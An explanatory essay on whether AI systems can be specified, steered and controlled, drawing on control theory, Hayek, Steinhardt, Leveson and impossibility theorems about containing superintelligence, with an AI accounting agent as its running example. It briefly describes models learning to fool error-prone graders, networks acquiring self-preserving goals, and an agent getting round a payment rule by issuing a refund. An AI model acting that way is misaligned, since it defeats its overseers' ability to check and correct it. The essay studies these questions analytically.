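# Can complex AI systems be fully specified, steered and controlled?

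## What does it mean to specify, steer and control an AI system?

Control over an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the ability to keep its behaviour and effects within a range that someone has chosen. To try to achieve this, people who build or use such systems write down what the system should do, train and instruct it accordingly, watch the results, and step in when something goes wrong. People disagree about how far this can succeed. Some critics hold that engineers overestimate their control over advanced AI because they treat a complex system as a machine with known parts and rules. Others answer that mathematical proof, better understanding, better training or continual correction can make control complete, or at least good enough.

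People disagree about whether AI can be controlled partly because they mean different things by "control". Two people could both be right if one says that nobody can control AI, meaning that nobody can be certain of everything a system will ever do, and the other says that engineers control it perfectly well, meaning that they can fix its mistakes and switch it off.

### How a language model comes by its behaviour

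Most of these systems are built on large language models, which are neural networks. A neural network is a huge set of simple calculating units that pass numbers to one another through connections of varying strength. These strengths, called weights, are set automatically by a training program. The program feeds the network an example, measures the error in the output, and adjusts the weights to make the next error slightly smaller. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by over 100 independent experts, contrasts this with ordinary software engineering because the model learns its task from data instead of following hand-written instructions.

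Training has two main phases. In pre-training, developers adjust the network to predict the next word-sized piece of text, using hundreds of billions to trillions of these pieces from books, code and web pages. The resulting model is good at continuing text but at little else. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) points out that a model at this stage may continue a question with another question, because questions often follow questions in the training text.

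Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant. Developers train it further on examples from the field they care about. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they also show people two candidate answers, ask which is better, and shift the weights towards the kind of answer people prefer. Where a program can check the result, as in mathematics or code, they reward correct results directly. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, recounts an experiment by Ouyang and colleagues in which raters preferred the answers of a model trained with human feedback to those of a much larger model trained without it. But raters supply only preferences between texts, not rules, and what the model does in a case that nobody rated depends on how the training happens to generalise.

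Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, contrasts language models with a food delivery app. The app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that function. But when a language model summarises a financial document, he writes, nobody knows precisely why it chooses certain words or occasionally makes a mistake. He repeats his co-founder Chris Olah's point that developers grow these systems more than they build them. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says the problem-solving strategies of the company's own models "arrive inscrutable to us".

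### Complex systems, emergence and mechanistic explanation

A complex system has many interacting parts, and its overall behaviour is hard to derive from the parts taken separately. A trained network is complex in this sense, because someone can read every weight and still not know how the model will handle an unusual invoice.

A system shows emergence when it behaves in ways that its parts do not on their own. For example, a traffic jam can creep backwards along a motorway while every car in it drives forwards.

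A mechanistic explanation takes a thing apart, identifies each part's role, and shows how the parts together produce the behaviour. Clocks are the standard example. The method also suits the delivery app, because programmers assigned its parts their roles. The parts of a neural network acquire whatever roles they have during training, and researchers have to work those roles out afterwards.

People may still be able to control a complex system. Road engineers, for example, use variable speed limits to smooth out traffic jams without predicting what any single driver will do. But complexity makes control harder, because designers can't know the system's behaviour simply from having written it.

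### Three tasks in one accounts department

Suppose a company has an AI agent do its accounting. An AI agent is a language model combined with software that gives it tools, memory and access to other programs, so that it can pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. This one enters invoices, pays suppliers, runs the payroll and prepares the monthly statements. Some companies already use AI for part of this work. Garner Health, a healthcare company with nearly 750 employees, has four people in accounting. In The Daily Upside's *Where CFOs Draw the Line on AI Authority*, its finance chief, Jake Shuster, says the company generates its bank reconciliations and monthly close through Anthropic's model Claude.

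A company that uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers has three separate tasks. The first is specification, which means saying what it wants the agent to do. "Pay suppliers on time" is a specification in ordinary language, but it doesn't cover duplicate invoices, disputed deliveries or suppliers who have just changed their bank details. A formal specification might forbid any payment to an account missing from the supplier register. The second task is steering, which means getting the agent to behave as specified. The developer steers by training, the company by instructions, and researchers can also edit a network's internal activity directly. The third is control, which means noticing when the agent departs from what the company wanted and correcting it.

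*Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why specifying and steering need to be separated. It tested more than 20 agents on 101 jobs that involved building a financial spreadsheet from scratch. Experts phrased the instructions as practitioners would, revised them to remove the ambiguities they found, and added written house standards, so the specification was about as careful as a real firm's. Most numerical errors still came from misread instructions or poor professional judgement. In one case, an agent paid the full monthly salary twice a month. That looks like a failure of steering, since the agent had the information but did not follow it. Another agent compared a gross profit that included other operating income with a budget figure that excluded it. This is closer to a failure of specification,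 because a trained accountant would not need to be told to avoid the mistake, but whoever writes instructions for an agent has to foresee it.

The best agent passed only 16 per cent of the jobs, but a pass required correct answers and near-complete compliance with a long list of quality criteria, down to layout and alignment of numbers. The agents stayed below 60 per cent on accuracy alone for jobs of medium difficulty or harder. Building a spreadsheet also differs from keeping live books, where a bank statement can reveal a wrong balance.

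Errors are hard to notice because wrong accounts look much like right ones. One job that Poeltl and colleagues describe covers 3,653 consecutive days, and an expense missing from the cash flow on one day distorts every day after it. Skipping a step in the valuation still yields a number that looks reasonable. In The Daily Upside, Kenneth Paqvalén, finance chief of Aptitude Software, therefore wants to be able to trace each output to the underlying transaction and accounting rule, and to reverse mistakes. He also wants a person to approve every entry that an AI prepares before he considers giving it more freedom. For agents that spend money, PYMNTS's *The $100 Million CFO’s Playbook for Onboarding AI Agents* adds transaction caps and permissions that the company can revoke immediately.

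### What control requires

Much of the writing about losing control of AI never defines control, as Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They define it as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not certain to happen anyway, and then to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls whether they win the lottery, because no honest method wins it reliably, or whether the sun rises, because it does so whatever anyone does. The reliability required depends on the goal and on the person who sets it. An engineer, for example, might settle for equipment that works 95 per cent of the time.

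Chin and colleagues define control by what people can achieve, which makes their definition wider than the usual one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Under Chin and colleagues' definition, a company can lose control of its accounts even while its agent follows instructions, because nobody reads the output any more. It can also keep control of its accounts without directing the agent's every step, as long as errors are discovered and the accounts end up correct.

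Chin and colleagues derive four requirements.

- **Goal setting.** Whoever is in control must be able to set goals and to change them. A company that cannot adapt its agent when the tax rules change has lost some control, even if the agent follows the old rules flawlessly.
- **A working control loop.** The loop runs from sensing to decision to intervention and back to sensing, so that the result of each action informs the next. A thermostat does this with temperature. In the accounts department, staff compare the books with the bank statement, decide what is wrong, correct it and compare again.
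- **Requisite variety.** The term comes from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, who gave it a mathematical form in 1956. A controller needs enough distinct responses to match the disturbances it must counter. A heater too weak for a blizzard fails this condition, and so does a thermostat that takes one reading a year. What counts is the range of responses that the controller will use in practice, which can be narrower than what it could do in principle.
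- **Aligned subsystems.** The goals of the parts must serve the goal of the whole. Give one agent the sub-goal of leaving no payment unmatched at the end of the month, and it can succeed by matching payments to the wrong invoices.

The last two requirements are in tension. An agent that may post only ten approved types of entry will stay within its limits, but it can't handle an eleventh type. Giving it more freedom lets it handle unusual transactions but also gives it more ways to go wrong.

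A loop can also exist on paper but fail in practice, as when several stages of human review add very little sensing. In May 2026 Starbucks Korea promoted a tumbler it called a "tank" on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that an AI tool had allegedly generated. Seven people reportedly took part in a four-stage approval process, as Chin and colleagues recount, and some signed off without opening the attachments. The slogan was reportedly added later and never submitted for approval. A boycott followed, and the chief executive lost the job.

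Control is always held by someone, at some level of detail. In an example from the same paper, a delivery company controls when parcels arrive but leaves the driving to its drivers. With the accounts agent, the developer controls the training, the company controls the instructions and permissions, and a clerk may control only the approval button. One of them can lose control while another keeps it. Responsibility is harder to divide. "It's still my name on the financial statements," Paqvalén told The Daily Upside, "not the AI vendor's."

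That concern with responsibility has its own literature, on meaningful human control, which grew out of debates on autonomous weapons. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, want people to understand how the system reaches its decisions, be able to intervene effectively and remain accountable. They propose that humans take a larger share of the decision as the risk rises. AI could handle routine data entry alone and make proposals under supervision where the risk is moderate, but in high-risk work it would only support a person who decides. An accounts department could use almost the same scheme, letting AI enter invoices alone but leaving decisions on large transfers to a person.

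### Four claims of falling strength

People who say that an AI system is "under control" may be making any of four claims. For the accounts agent they come out like this:

1. **Full control.** The agent behaves acceptably in every relevant respect, in every situation, for as long as it runs.
2. **A guarantee of stated properties.** Someone can prove, under stated assumptions, that certain things will not happen. For instance, no single payment above $10,000 leaves the company without a person's approval.
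3. **A low measured failure rate.** In tests or in use, staff find a wrong entry in, say, one case out of 1,000.
4. **The ability to correct or stop the system.** Wrong entries occur, but staff find and reverse them, and can switch the agent off.

Few researchers claim full control, and Chin and colleagues use their requirements to explain why nobody should. No goal is certain to be achieved, no control loop is perfectly designed or free of faults, and no controller can respond to every possible disturbance. Anyone who delegates work to others who set their own goals also gives up some control. This applies to companies and governments as much as to AI, so it is a weak reason for singling AI out.

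A guarantee can be fairly easy to provide. The payment software can enforce the $10,000 limit outside the language model, so the limit holds even if nobody understands the model. But this only rules out single payments above $10,000, so the agent could still make two payments of $6,000 or send $9,000 to a fraudster. The guarantee also depends on the agent having no other way to access the money.

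Failure rates are easier to obtain but also easier to misread. An agent with an error rate of one in 1,000 that makes 10,000 entries a month will make about ten mistakes in that time. If the errors are independent, the chance of a month without mistakes is roughly one in 22,000. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 entries in a row without a mistake, and the result applies only to entries like those in the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose evidence runs to late 2025, warns that tests before release do not reliably predict how systems perform in real use. It also concludes that current techniques reduce failures, but not to the level that many high-stakes uses require.

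Being able to correct or stop a system requires the least of the system but a lot of the people around it, who must notice a problem in time and have a remedy that still works. Staff can reverse a wrong journal entry, but they may never get back money sent to a fraudster. Chin and colleagues consider the ability to correct or stop a system the sensible target because some failures will always occur, and people should make sure they can recover from them.

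The order from strong to weak is rough. Full control would imply the other three, but those three do not imply one another. For example, a company may be able to switch off an agent reliably even though the agent performs terribly. Another agent may have a superb record, but nobody dares to switch it off because so much of the business depends on it.

Many disputes about AI control arise because one side attacks one of these claims while the other defends a different one. In an example from social theory that Chin and colleagues discuss, Watson and Brezovec argued in 2025 that outsiders can only "perturb" a complex social system and never control it, and recommended observing the system and shaping its conditions. The reply is that doing this is already an imperfect kind of control if it reliably brings about what one wants. The two sides agree about most of the mechanism, but the critics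 reject command over the whole system, while their opponents defend a capacity to steer and correct it.

The same mistake happens in the other direction. If a single error would ruin a customer's business, the customer needs a guarantee, and a developer who reports one error in 1,000 has not given one. Similarly, an off switch does little for someone worried about a payment that has already gone through.

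## Why do critics call confidence in technical control mechanistic or scientistic?

Critics call engineers' thinking mechanistic when they treat an AI system like a clock. They call it scientistic when engineers apply methods that worked on much simpler things to AI just as confidently. The economist Friedrich Hayek gave "scientism" this meaning while writing about markets and governments, decades before language models. Others use the word for the belief that science is the only way to know anything, which *The Folly of Scientism* in The New Atlantis attacks. Critics of AI engineering reuse most of Hayek's argument, though one step of it fits a neural network badly.

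### Patterns and particulars

In his Nobel Prize lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge*, Hayek (1974) told his fellow economists that their advice had caused the inflation of the day. He traced the error to a "mechanical and uncritical application of habits of thought" formed in other fields, above all physics. Many economists believed that a government could keep everyone in work by keeping total spending high enough. They had figures for total spending and total employment, and the two did rise and fall roughly together. Hayek thought that unemployment came mainly from a mismatch between the goods people wanted and where workers and materials had ended up. Nobody could measure that mismatch, because nobody knew which prices and wages would remove it. So economists, he argued, treated the link they could measure as the only one that mattered.

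Physicists mostly avoid this problem. Often a few variables determine the outcome, as with a thrown ball. When there are very many, as with the molecules of a gas, physicists can use averages because it hardly matters which molecule is where. Hayek used the mathematician Warren Weaver's term "organized complexity" for cases where neither approach works. In an economy, the outcome depends on how the elements connect, which averages leave out, so a specific prediction requires full information about each element. In *The theory of complex phenomena*, Hayek (1964) had already used computers as an example, arguing that an observer learns little from statistics on a population of computers unless he also has the code.

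We can then predict patterns but not particular events. Hayek's example is a ball game between players of about equal skill. A spectator who knows the rules of various games can soon tell which game is being played and what kinds of moves to expect. To predict the result, the spectator would need to know the state of every player's attention, heart, lungs and muscles at each moment. Hayek insisted that predicting patterns is still science, because events can prove the predictions wrong.

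This argument was convenient for Hayek, who admitted that nobody could test his own explanation of unemployment statistically. He was asking his audience to drop a theory with some statistical support for one with none. A defender of the spending theory could fairly reply that a rough correlation is better than nothing. But Hayek's general claim about complex orders doesn't depend on whether he was right about unemployment in the 1970s.

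Hayek still thought people should act on complex systems, but like a gardener who provides good conditions for growth rather than a craftsman who shapes each piece. Chris Olah has remarked that developers grow AI systems more than they build them, which puts developers in the gardener's position. A gardener can't choose the shape of a single leaf, but she has control by the definition that Chin and colleagues use, because she picks the seed, prunes, weeds and reliably gets tomatoes.

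The economists Hayek criticized measured the wrong thing. The planners whom the political scientist James C. Scott described in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) went further and changed the world to fit their measurements. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, German foresters learned to measure a forest by its volume of saleable timber. They then cleared mixed woodland and planted trees of a single species and age in straight rows. The first crop was excellent, but the next was disappointing because the clearing had removed the undergrowth, dead wood, insects and fungi that kept the soil fertile, none of which the foresters had measured. Because trees grow slowly, the method looked like a great success for about a century.

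Scott accepted that states need some simplification, since they cannot collect taxes without records. In the disasters he studied, which include Soviet collective farms and the forced resettlement of Tanzanian villagers, planners had great faith in a design and enough power to impose it on people who could not resist. Local people knew things that the plan left out, but the planners did not have to listen to them. The parallel with AI is loose, because a developer doesn't command a population. It is closest where a company reorganises its work so that an agent can handle it. For example, an accounts department might stop phoning suppliers because the calls didn't fit the agent's forms, and learn only a year later why the calls were needed.

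### From economies to neural networks

In 2023 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, applied this style of argument to neural networks. Engineers usually make systems safe by using reliable parts, designing modules that fail separately, and adding spare parts. Steinhardt considered this approach useful but insufficient for deep networks, because they are complex adaptive systems whose components adjust to their surroundings and to one another.

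Attempts at control can backfire. A city builds a highway to relieve congestion, but it attracts so many drivers that congestion gets worse. A park introduces a predator to remove an invasive species, but the predator also eats native animals. A central bank cuts interest rates to encourage growth, but investors put the cheap money into a bubble.

Steinhardt attributed such failures to emergence and feedback. Because of emergence, nobody can trace a failure to a single faulty component or easily predict how the system will develop. Feedback among its components means the system may absorb a large intervention or overreact to a small one. It may also adapt to the intervention, as drivers do when a new road opens. And since order can arise without anyone in charge, there may be no obvious place to intervene.

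The usual engineering tools work less well on complex systems. Delivering an intervention more reliably doesn't help if the system reacts against it. For example, a government can test a public message on many audiences, send it through every channel and still provoke a backlash. Modules don't stay separate if they interact for long enough. Steinhardt's example is the United States government, whose branches have found ways to exercise power beyond their original scope. Redundancy protects functions that engineers want to keep, as in an aircraft, but also functions they want to remove. If a city closes one street, traffic moves to another. Neural networks often learn several copies of the same function, so a researcher who disables one copy may see no change.

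Steinhardt's most worrying suggestion was that networks might acquire goals in the way that ant colonies and organisations do. An ant colony finds food and defends its nest although each ant follows simple rules, and an organisation can work to preserve and enlarge itself although no employee set out to do that. But artificial neurons, unlike ants and firms, are not adaptive agents. Steinhardt answered, speculating by analogy, that groups of neurons might come to act like agents, much as a compulsion in a human brain produces reasons for its own continuation. His argument was stronger when he pointed out that the users, companies and other AI systems around a network adapt to it, whatever its neurons do. He also conceded that resistance to change and emergent goals were not yet common in deep networks.

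He mostly advised developers to keep trying. He wanted them to start with high-quality oversight, since a model that begins with error-prone graders might learn to fool them and keep getting better at it as the graders improve. He also suggested deploying a variety of models, training them to stop pursuing a goal after a certain point, and not building some systems at all.

Dan Hendrycks, who had been a doctoral student in Steinhardt's lab, and Thomas Woodside had made a similar case in 2022. They pointed out that a deep network spreads each concept over many components, that the components interact through many weak links, and that training organises the network internally without a designer's plan. They concluded that reductionism is not enough. Hendrycks has since argued on similar grounds against mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network through its internal parts.

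The spread of an infection is thoroughly nonlinear, but epidemiologists can still analyse it into parts. They divide a population into groups, write equations for how the infection passes between them, and compute the result step by step. This works, although it gives them likely ranges instead of certainties.

Hendrycks and Woodside drew many of their practical lessons from John Gall's *The Systems Bible*, first published in 1975. One is that people ordinarily cannot predict how a complex system will fail by studying its structure, so reasoning alone will not produce a flawless solution. Another is that a system behaves differently when it is enlarged, so showing that a small model is safe does not prove that a larger one will be. Gall was a paediatrician, and his book is a humorous collection of maxims. They are plausible, but only experiments can settle whether they hold for neural networks.

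Hendrycks and Woodside thought that failures were inevitable but catastrophes were not. They recommended many partial safeguards and an organisation that takes safety seriously, rather than one perfect mechanism. Hendrycks's online textbook, AI Safety Book, describes AI safety as a "wicked problem" that needs continuing effort, rather than a mathematical puzzle with a permanent solution.

### The same charge against people who fear AI

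Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) criticize people who predict that AI will escape human control, rather than confident engineers, for having a mechanistic worldview.

In September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large indexes of academic journals, for papers that connected AI with terms such as "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI". The search returned 233 entries, and 81 remained after they removed duplicates and papers that did not focus on the subject. At least two of the three authors read each paper and recorded how it defined AI, how it treated time and probability, and what social and material conditions it mentioned.

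Many of the papers compared machines with humans as rivals and defined intelligence as functions taken from engineering. Almost none of the 81 papers discussed the chips, money, ownership and politics on which any future AI depends. Many also treated the future as something one can calculate, and one author put the chance of human-level AI within a few years at 5 per cent. Bareis and colleagues see behind such figures a belief that one can model any event, however complex, and they argue that the figures give their authors an authority that careful description would not. Hayek had complained in his lecture about the publicity for *The Limits to Growth*, a computer-based forecast, for much the same reason.

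The review is evidence about a body of writing more than about AI. Its search terms select papers on catastrophe, so it cannot show how engineers who trust their controls reason. Bareis and colleagues mostly report their findings as "many papers" or "a considerable proportion", without counts, so a reader can't tell whether 20 papers or 70 fit the description. They also go beyond their evidence when they call these futures "wishful worries" rather than plausible ones, because a danger may exist even if the arguments for it are bad.

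Their review still does not tie the charge of mechanistic thinking to any one conclusion about AI. A forecaster who calculates when disaster will occur and an engineer who calculates that it won't may both trust calculation too much.

### Can people build what they cannot specify?

Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, think that complexity is a reason to relax. Nobody need worry about controlling a superhuman AI, they argue, because nobody can ever build one. Their argument runs as follows:

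1. The only way to engineer human-level general intelligence is to write software that emulates the human brain and nervous system.
2. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system, and the brain is a complex system.
4. Human-level AI is therefore impossible, much as a perpetual motion machine is.

They extend the verdict to machines with the general abilities of a crow.

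William Rapaport, a colleague of Smith's at the University at Buffalo, thinks Landgrebe and Smith have shown only that we don't know how to build artificial general intelligence, not that it is impossible. The laws of physics rule out perpetual motion, and mathematicians have proved that no program can work out, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, finds no proof of that kind in their book. Instead, Landgrebe and Smith argue that existing mathematics cannot fully model the brain, and cite eminent physicists who doubted that new mathematics would do better.

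Rapaport also questions the need for emulation. An emulation reproduces the inner workings of the original, whereas a simulation need only produce the same behaviour, which is what most AI researchers want. The behaviour need not be perfect either, since people also act on incomplete models of the world and usually manage well enough.

People often build things that they cannot fully analyse, and Rapaport notes that Landgrebe and Smith's own examples include steam engines and computers. Language models are now the obvious example. Landgrebe and Smith held that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a network to respond appropriately in any given conversation. Developers have since trained networks that converse on almost any subject, specifying only the training and using no predictive model of language or the brain. This undermines the premise that builders must first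 be able to model what they build, though it doesn't prove that the same method can produce every human ability.

Training lets engineers build systems that they cannot specify. This weakens Landgrebe and Smith's argument, but it also makes control harder. If people could build only what they could specify, every working system would come with a specification and be much easier to control. A trained system can instead have abilities that nobody can fully describe.

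Rapaport defends AI by arguing that it only has to be good enough. He suggests judging self-driving cars by whether they have fewer serious accidents than human drivers, which is a sensible standard for cars. Extending this defence to control also requires a separate argument, because even a reduced number of failures may be too many if they are irreversible.

### How much is a neural network like an economy?

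Rapaport suspects that part of Landgrebe and Smith's argument is true only by definition. They call a system complex if nobody can model it well enough for reliable engineering, then conclude that nobody can model complex systems. He points out that the specialists they cite on complexity say the opposite. Steinhardt's argument faces the same objection, because if "complex" partly means "hard to understand", then "complex systems are hard to control" is close to a tautology.

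Hayek avoids this by defining complexity by the number of variables a model needs. On his definition, the claim that complex systems resist control is empirical, and it has exceptions. Smallpox spread through a vast system of people, cities and trade routes, and vaccination eradicated it. Drivers in Stockholm adapted to the congestion charge by driving into the centre less, as the city intended. Steinhardt picked examples of control going wrong, so they cannot show how often it goes wrong. His treatment of modularity has a similar gap. The branches of the American government have overstepped their bounds, but they might have behaved far worse without separation of powers.

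Steinhardt had GPT-4 produce the examples of complex systems and the reasons they are hard to control. One critic joked that this was evidence that GPT-4 was fairly easy to control. The joke has a serious point, because asking for text, reading it and editing it is a control loop, and it worked here.

The highway and predator examples also involve only one attempt at control. A real controller watches what happens and tries again, as a central bank can by raising interest rates when it sees a bubble forming. But the system can also adapt to repeated attempts. Too weak a dose of antibiotic kills the vulnerable bacteria and leaves the resistant ones to multiply, which makes the next round of treatment harder. Steinhardt's worry about error-prone graders is similar. Controllers must also survive a failure to learn from it, so they could not learn from a failure that caused human extinction.

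The comparison between a neural network and an economy is weakest when it comes to access to the facts. Hayek thought the difficulty with complex phenomena was finding out the particular facts, and that a computer given all of them could easily work out the prediction. In an economy, those facts are scattered among millions of people, whereas in a neural network they are stored in a file, so the developer of an accounts agent has every weight. A finance ministry can't rerun 1974 with a different interest rate, but the developer can copy the model 10,000 times, give each copy a different awkward invoice, and go back to last week's version if this week's is worse.

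Neural networks are hard to explain even though researchers have complete data about them, which is not what Hayek's reasoning would lead us to expect. *Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, a paper on Hayek's method, suggests that the difficulty can lie in the theory rather than the data, because a model of a complex phenomenon may leave so much unspecified that even complete data would not yield a full explanation. Researchers who study neural networks lack that theory. The developer can find out what her agent does with a particular invoice by running it, but she can't reliably say what it will do with all the invoices nobody has tried. Her problem is almost the reverse of the economist's, who may know the general pattern but can't predict particular outcomes.

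Engineers also cannot copy and rerun the people around a model as they can the model itself. A test contains no real fraudster who probes the agent until he learns which changes of bank details it accepts, and no clerk who stops reading after six months of correct entries. On a larger scale, Steinhardt suggested that if writing assistants make one style of prose easier to produce, that style may come to dominate and then enter the text on which developers train the next models. The comparison with an economy is therefore poor for a fixed model under test but much better once the same model is working among people. A test result that an engineer is right to trust may not justify the same confidence when the model is used in an office.

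### Controlling the whole without mastering every part

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who has worked for decades on the safety of aircraft, spacecraft and other dangerous systems, accepts much of this criticism but still aims for control. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that accidents can happen even when every part works as designed. One example is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that the landing legs produced a brief signal as they unfolded, which the software registered as touchdown, and that it then shut off the engines while the craft was still about 40 metres up.

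The legs had moved as expected, and the software had followed its instructions. More reliable legs would not have saved the craft, and a spare computer running the same program would have made the same mistake. The fault lay in how the parts interacted, and Leveson concludes that engineers have to treat safety as a property of the whole system.

Her method starts with the losses people want to avoid and works back to constraints that the whole system must satisfy. Analysts then map who or what enforces each constraint, including managers, regulators and software. They check whether each command in the system could do harm if it is not given, is given when it should not be, is given at the wrong time, or lasts too long or not long enough. Finally, they look for reasons a controller might act in these ways. Often its model of the situation is wrong, as the lander's was.

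For the accounts agent, one such loss is money sent to a fraudster. A suitable constraint would be that no payment goes to new bank details until somebody has phoned the supplier on the old number. The analysts would ask who makes the call, whether the payment software waits for it, and what happens at the end of the month when the clerk has an hour to make 40 calls. They can do this without knowing what any weight in the network does. A person who thinks mechanistically would look for the faulty component, but there may not be one. The money can be lost because the deadline is impossible, even if the agent is accurate and the clerk is diligent.

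The method depends on people thinking of the relevant losses and dangerous commands beforehand. Leveson developed it largely for systems whose software doesn't look for new ways to reach its goal. An agent under pressure to clear a disputed balance might issue a refund instead of a supplier payment, so the rule about phone calls wouldn't apply.

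## Do theorems about computation show that advanced AI cannot be controlled?

The examples of highways, forests and lost spacecraft suggest that attempts to control a complex system often fail, but they can't prove that every attempt must. Some critics think mathematics can prove this, citing theorems about what no computer program can ever work out, the most famous of which dates from 1936. The theorems are sound, and everyone in the dispute accepts them, but people disagree about whether they apply to any AI system that someone would actually build.

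### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A program is a finite list of instructions. Some programs finish, or halt, such as one that counts down from ten and then stops. Others run forever, such as one that keeps switching a light on and off with no instruction to stop.

Reading a program doesn't always tell you whether it will halt. Suppose a program checks whether each even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes, and halts if it finds one that isn't. A student could write it in a few minutes, but nobody knows whether it would ever halt, because the existence of such a number has been an open question since 1742.

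Alan Turing proved in 1936 that nobody can write a perfect halting checker, a program that always answers correctly whether any given program halts on a given input. If one existed, someone could write a program that uses the checker to predict its own behaviour and then does the opposite. The program would loop for ever if the checker answered "halts" and halt if it answered "runs for ever", so the checker would be wrong either way. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) compare this to an author who looks up a library catalogue's prediction of whether he will write a sequel, then does the reverse.

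Improving the checker doesn't help, since the prankster can write a new program that defeats the improved version. But the proof shows only that every checker fails on at least one program. We can still work out what the countdown program does.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the halting result to almost anything else a program might do. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no checker can correctly sort all programs into the two groups. For example, no checker can determine for every program whether it will ever make a payment above $10,000. The theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether it is longer than 100 lines, which is easy to check.

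### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply this to an AI far more intelligent than any human. They imagine containment software built around a perfect harm checker. The checker examines the AI's program and the state of the world, and works out whether running the program will harm people. If so, the software blocks it, and otherwise lets it run. Their argument that no such checker can exist goes like this:

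1. Take any program and any input to it.
2. Write a second program that first runs the original program on that input, sealed off so that this step can't hurt anyone, and then does something harmful.
3. The second program reaches the harmful step only if the original program halts.
4. Give the second program to the harm checker. If the answer is "harmful", the original program halts. If the answer is "harmless", it runs for ever.
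5. The harm checker would therefore solve the halting problem for every program. Turing proved that nothing can do this, so no perfect harm checker exists.

To connect this with superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a machine could run any program and could take at least one harmful action. The first assumption is mild, because any laptop with enough memory can also run any program. But a machine that could run any program may only run a few kinds, and the theorem doesn't establish whether those few are hard to check.

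Their definition of containment is also demanding. The software must block the AI when it would do harm and allow it to act otherwise. An AI locked in a box with no way to communicate would not count as contained, however safe it was, because they consider such an AI useless. They have therefore ruled out only a checker that never allows harm and never blocks a harmless action.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues softened their claim over time. In the abstract of their 2016 preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, they called containment impossible in principle. In the journal version they wrote "total containment", and added that approximate methods might leave "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". That is a large concession, because an engineer who could make the error rate as small as she liked would have better control over an AI than anyone has over a car.

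The Max Planck Society, one of the researchers' employers, announced the result less carefully, under the headline *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, although the article itself reports only that no single algorithm can decide whether an AI would do harm. Yuan (2021) reports that Alfonseca compared the problem to controlling a human being "in all circumstances". Nobody has that much control over a person, but employers and courts manage with much less control.

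### Yampolskiy's wider case

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks that the halting problem is one obstacle among many. Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and argues that people can't be certain of having both safety and control. He distinguishes four kinds of control by what a self-driving car does when its passenger says "Please stop the car!":

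- **Explicit control.** The car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway.
- **Implicit control.** The car pulls over at the first safe place.
- **Aligned control.** The car guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
- **Delegated control.** The car doesn't wait for an order. It stops at the gym because it has calculated that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

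His proof against explicit control is the order "Disobey!" Whether an AI obeys this order or disobeys it, it has disobeyed. This shows that no machine can comply with every possible order, but a company needs its agent to follow only the orders it has reason to give, which don't include this one. Soldiers couldn't obey it either, yet armies can still command them. Accounting software can reject such an order with an error message, as a calculator does when someone divides by zero.

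Yampolskiy argues against delegated control by criticizing a proposal from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and were more the people they wished to be. Yampolskiy replies that those improved people would have different values from ours, so the AI would serve them rather than us and might reshape us to match them. This is a serious objection, but it is a philosophical argument, not a theorem. It also doesn't cover ordinary delegation, such as when a company leaves routine invoices to an AI agent and can take the job back.

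He gives no separate proof against implicit and aligned control. He treats them as mixtures of the two extremes, and says these mixtures guarantee neither safety nor control. But a mixture of two bad extremes may be fine, just as a shower can be comfortable at a setting between freezing and scalding.

Yampolskiy adds theorems from other fields, including one from Ashby, whose condition on the variety of a controller's responses Chin and colleagues adopted. Ashby pointed out that a controller that reacts to errors can never be perfect, because if it removed every error it would have nothing left to react to. Yampolskiy counts this as evidence that AI is uncontrollable, but an imperfect controller can still work well enough. A thermostat, for example, keeps a home warm even though it turns on the heating only after the room has cooled a little.

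Yampolskiy also puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks control is possible. He says that computer scientists normally show that a problem can be solved before they invest in solving it, and that nobody has done this for AI control. This description of research is doubtful, since people often work on problems without knowing whether a solution exists. Yampolskiy himself quotes Yudkowsky's warning that calling a challenge impossible makes a claim about every approach anyone will ever think of.

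The demand makes more sense when applied to deployment. A drug company has to show that its drug is safe before selling it, and the developer of a dangerous AI could reasonably face the same rule. But regulators ask drug companies for evidence from trials, not proof that no patient will ever be harmed. Yampolskiy answers that partial safety is not enough when humanity's survival is at stake. That may be right, but it is a judgement about how much risk to accept, which no theorem about computation settles.

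He also concedes that a program for playing noughts and crosses is "in every sense fully controllable, explainable and safe". So control is possible for some AI, and we can't use the halting problem to determine where, between such a program and a superintelligence, it stops being possible.

### What the theorems assume

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) collects more than 40 results and conjectures of this kind and sorts them by how they work. Each category depends on a condition, and people can sometimes avoid the limit by changing that condition.

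| Kind of limit | Example | What it depends on | What can loosen it |
|---|---|---|---|
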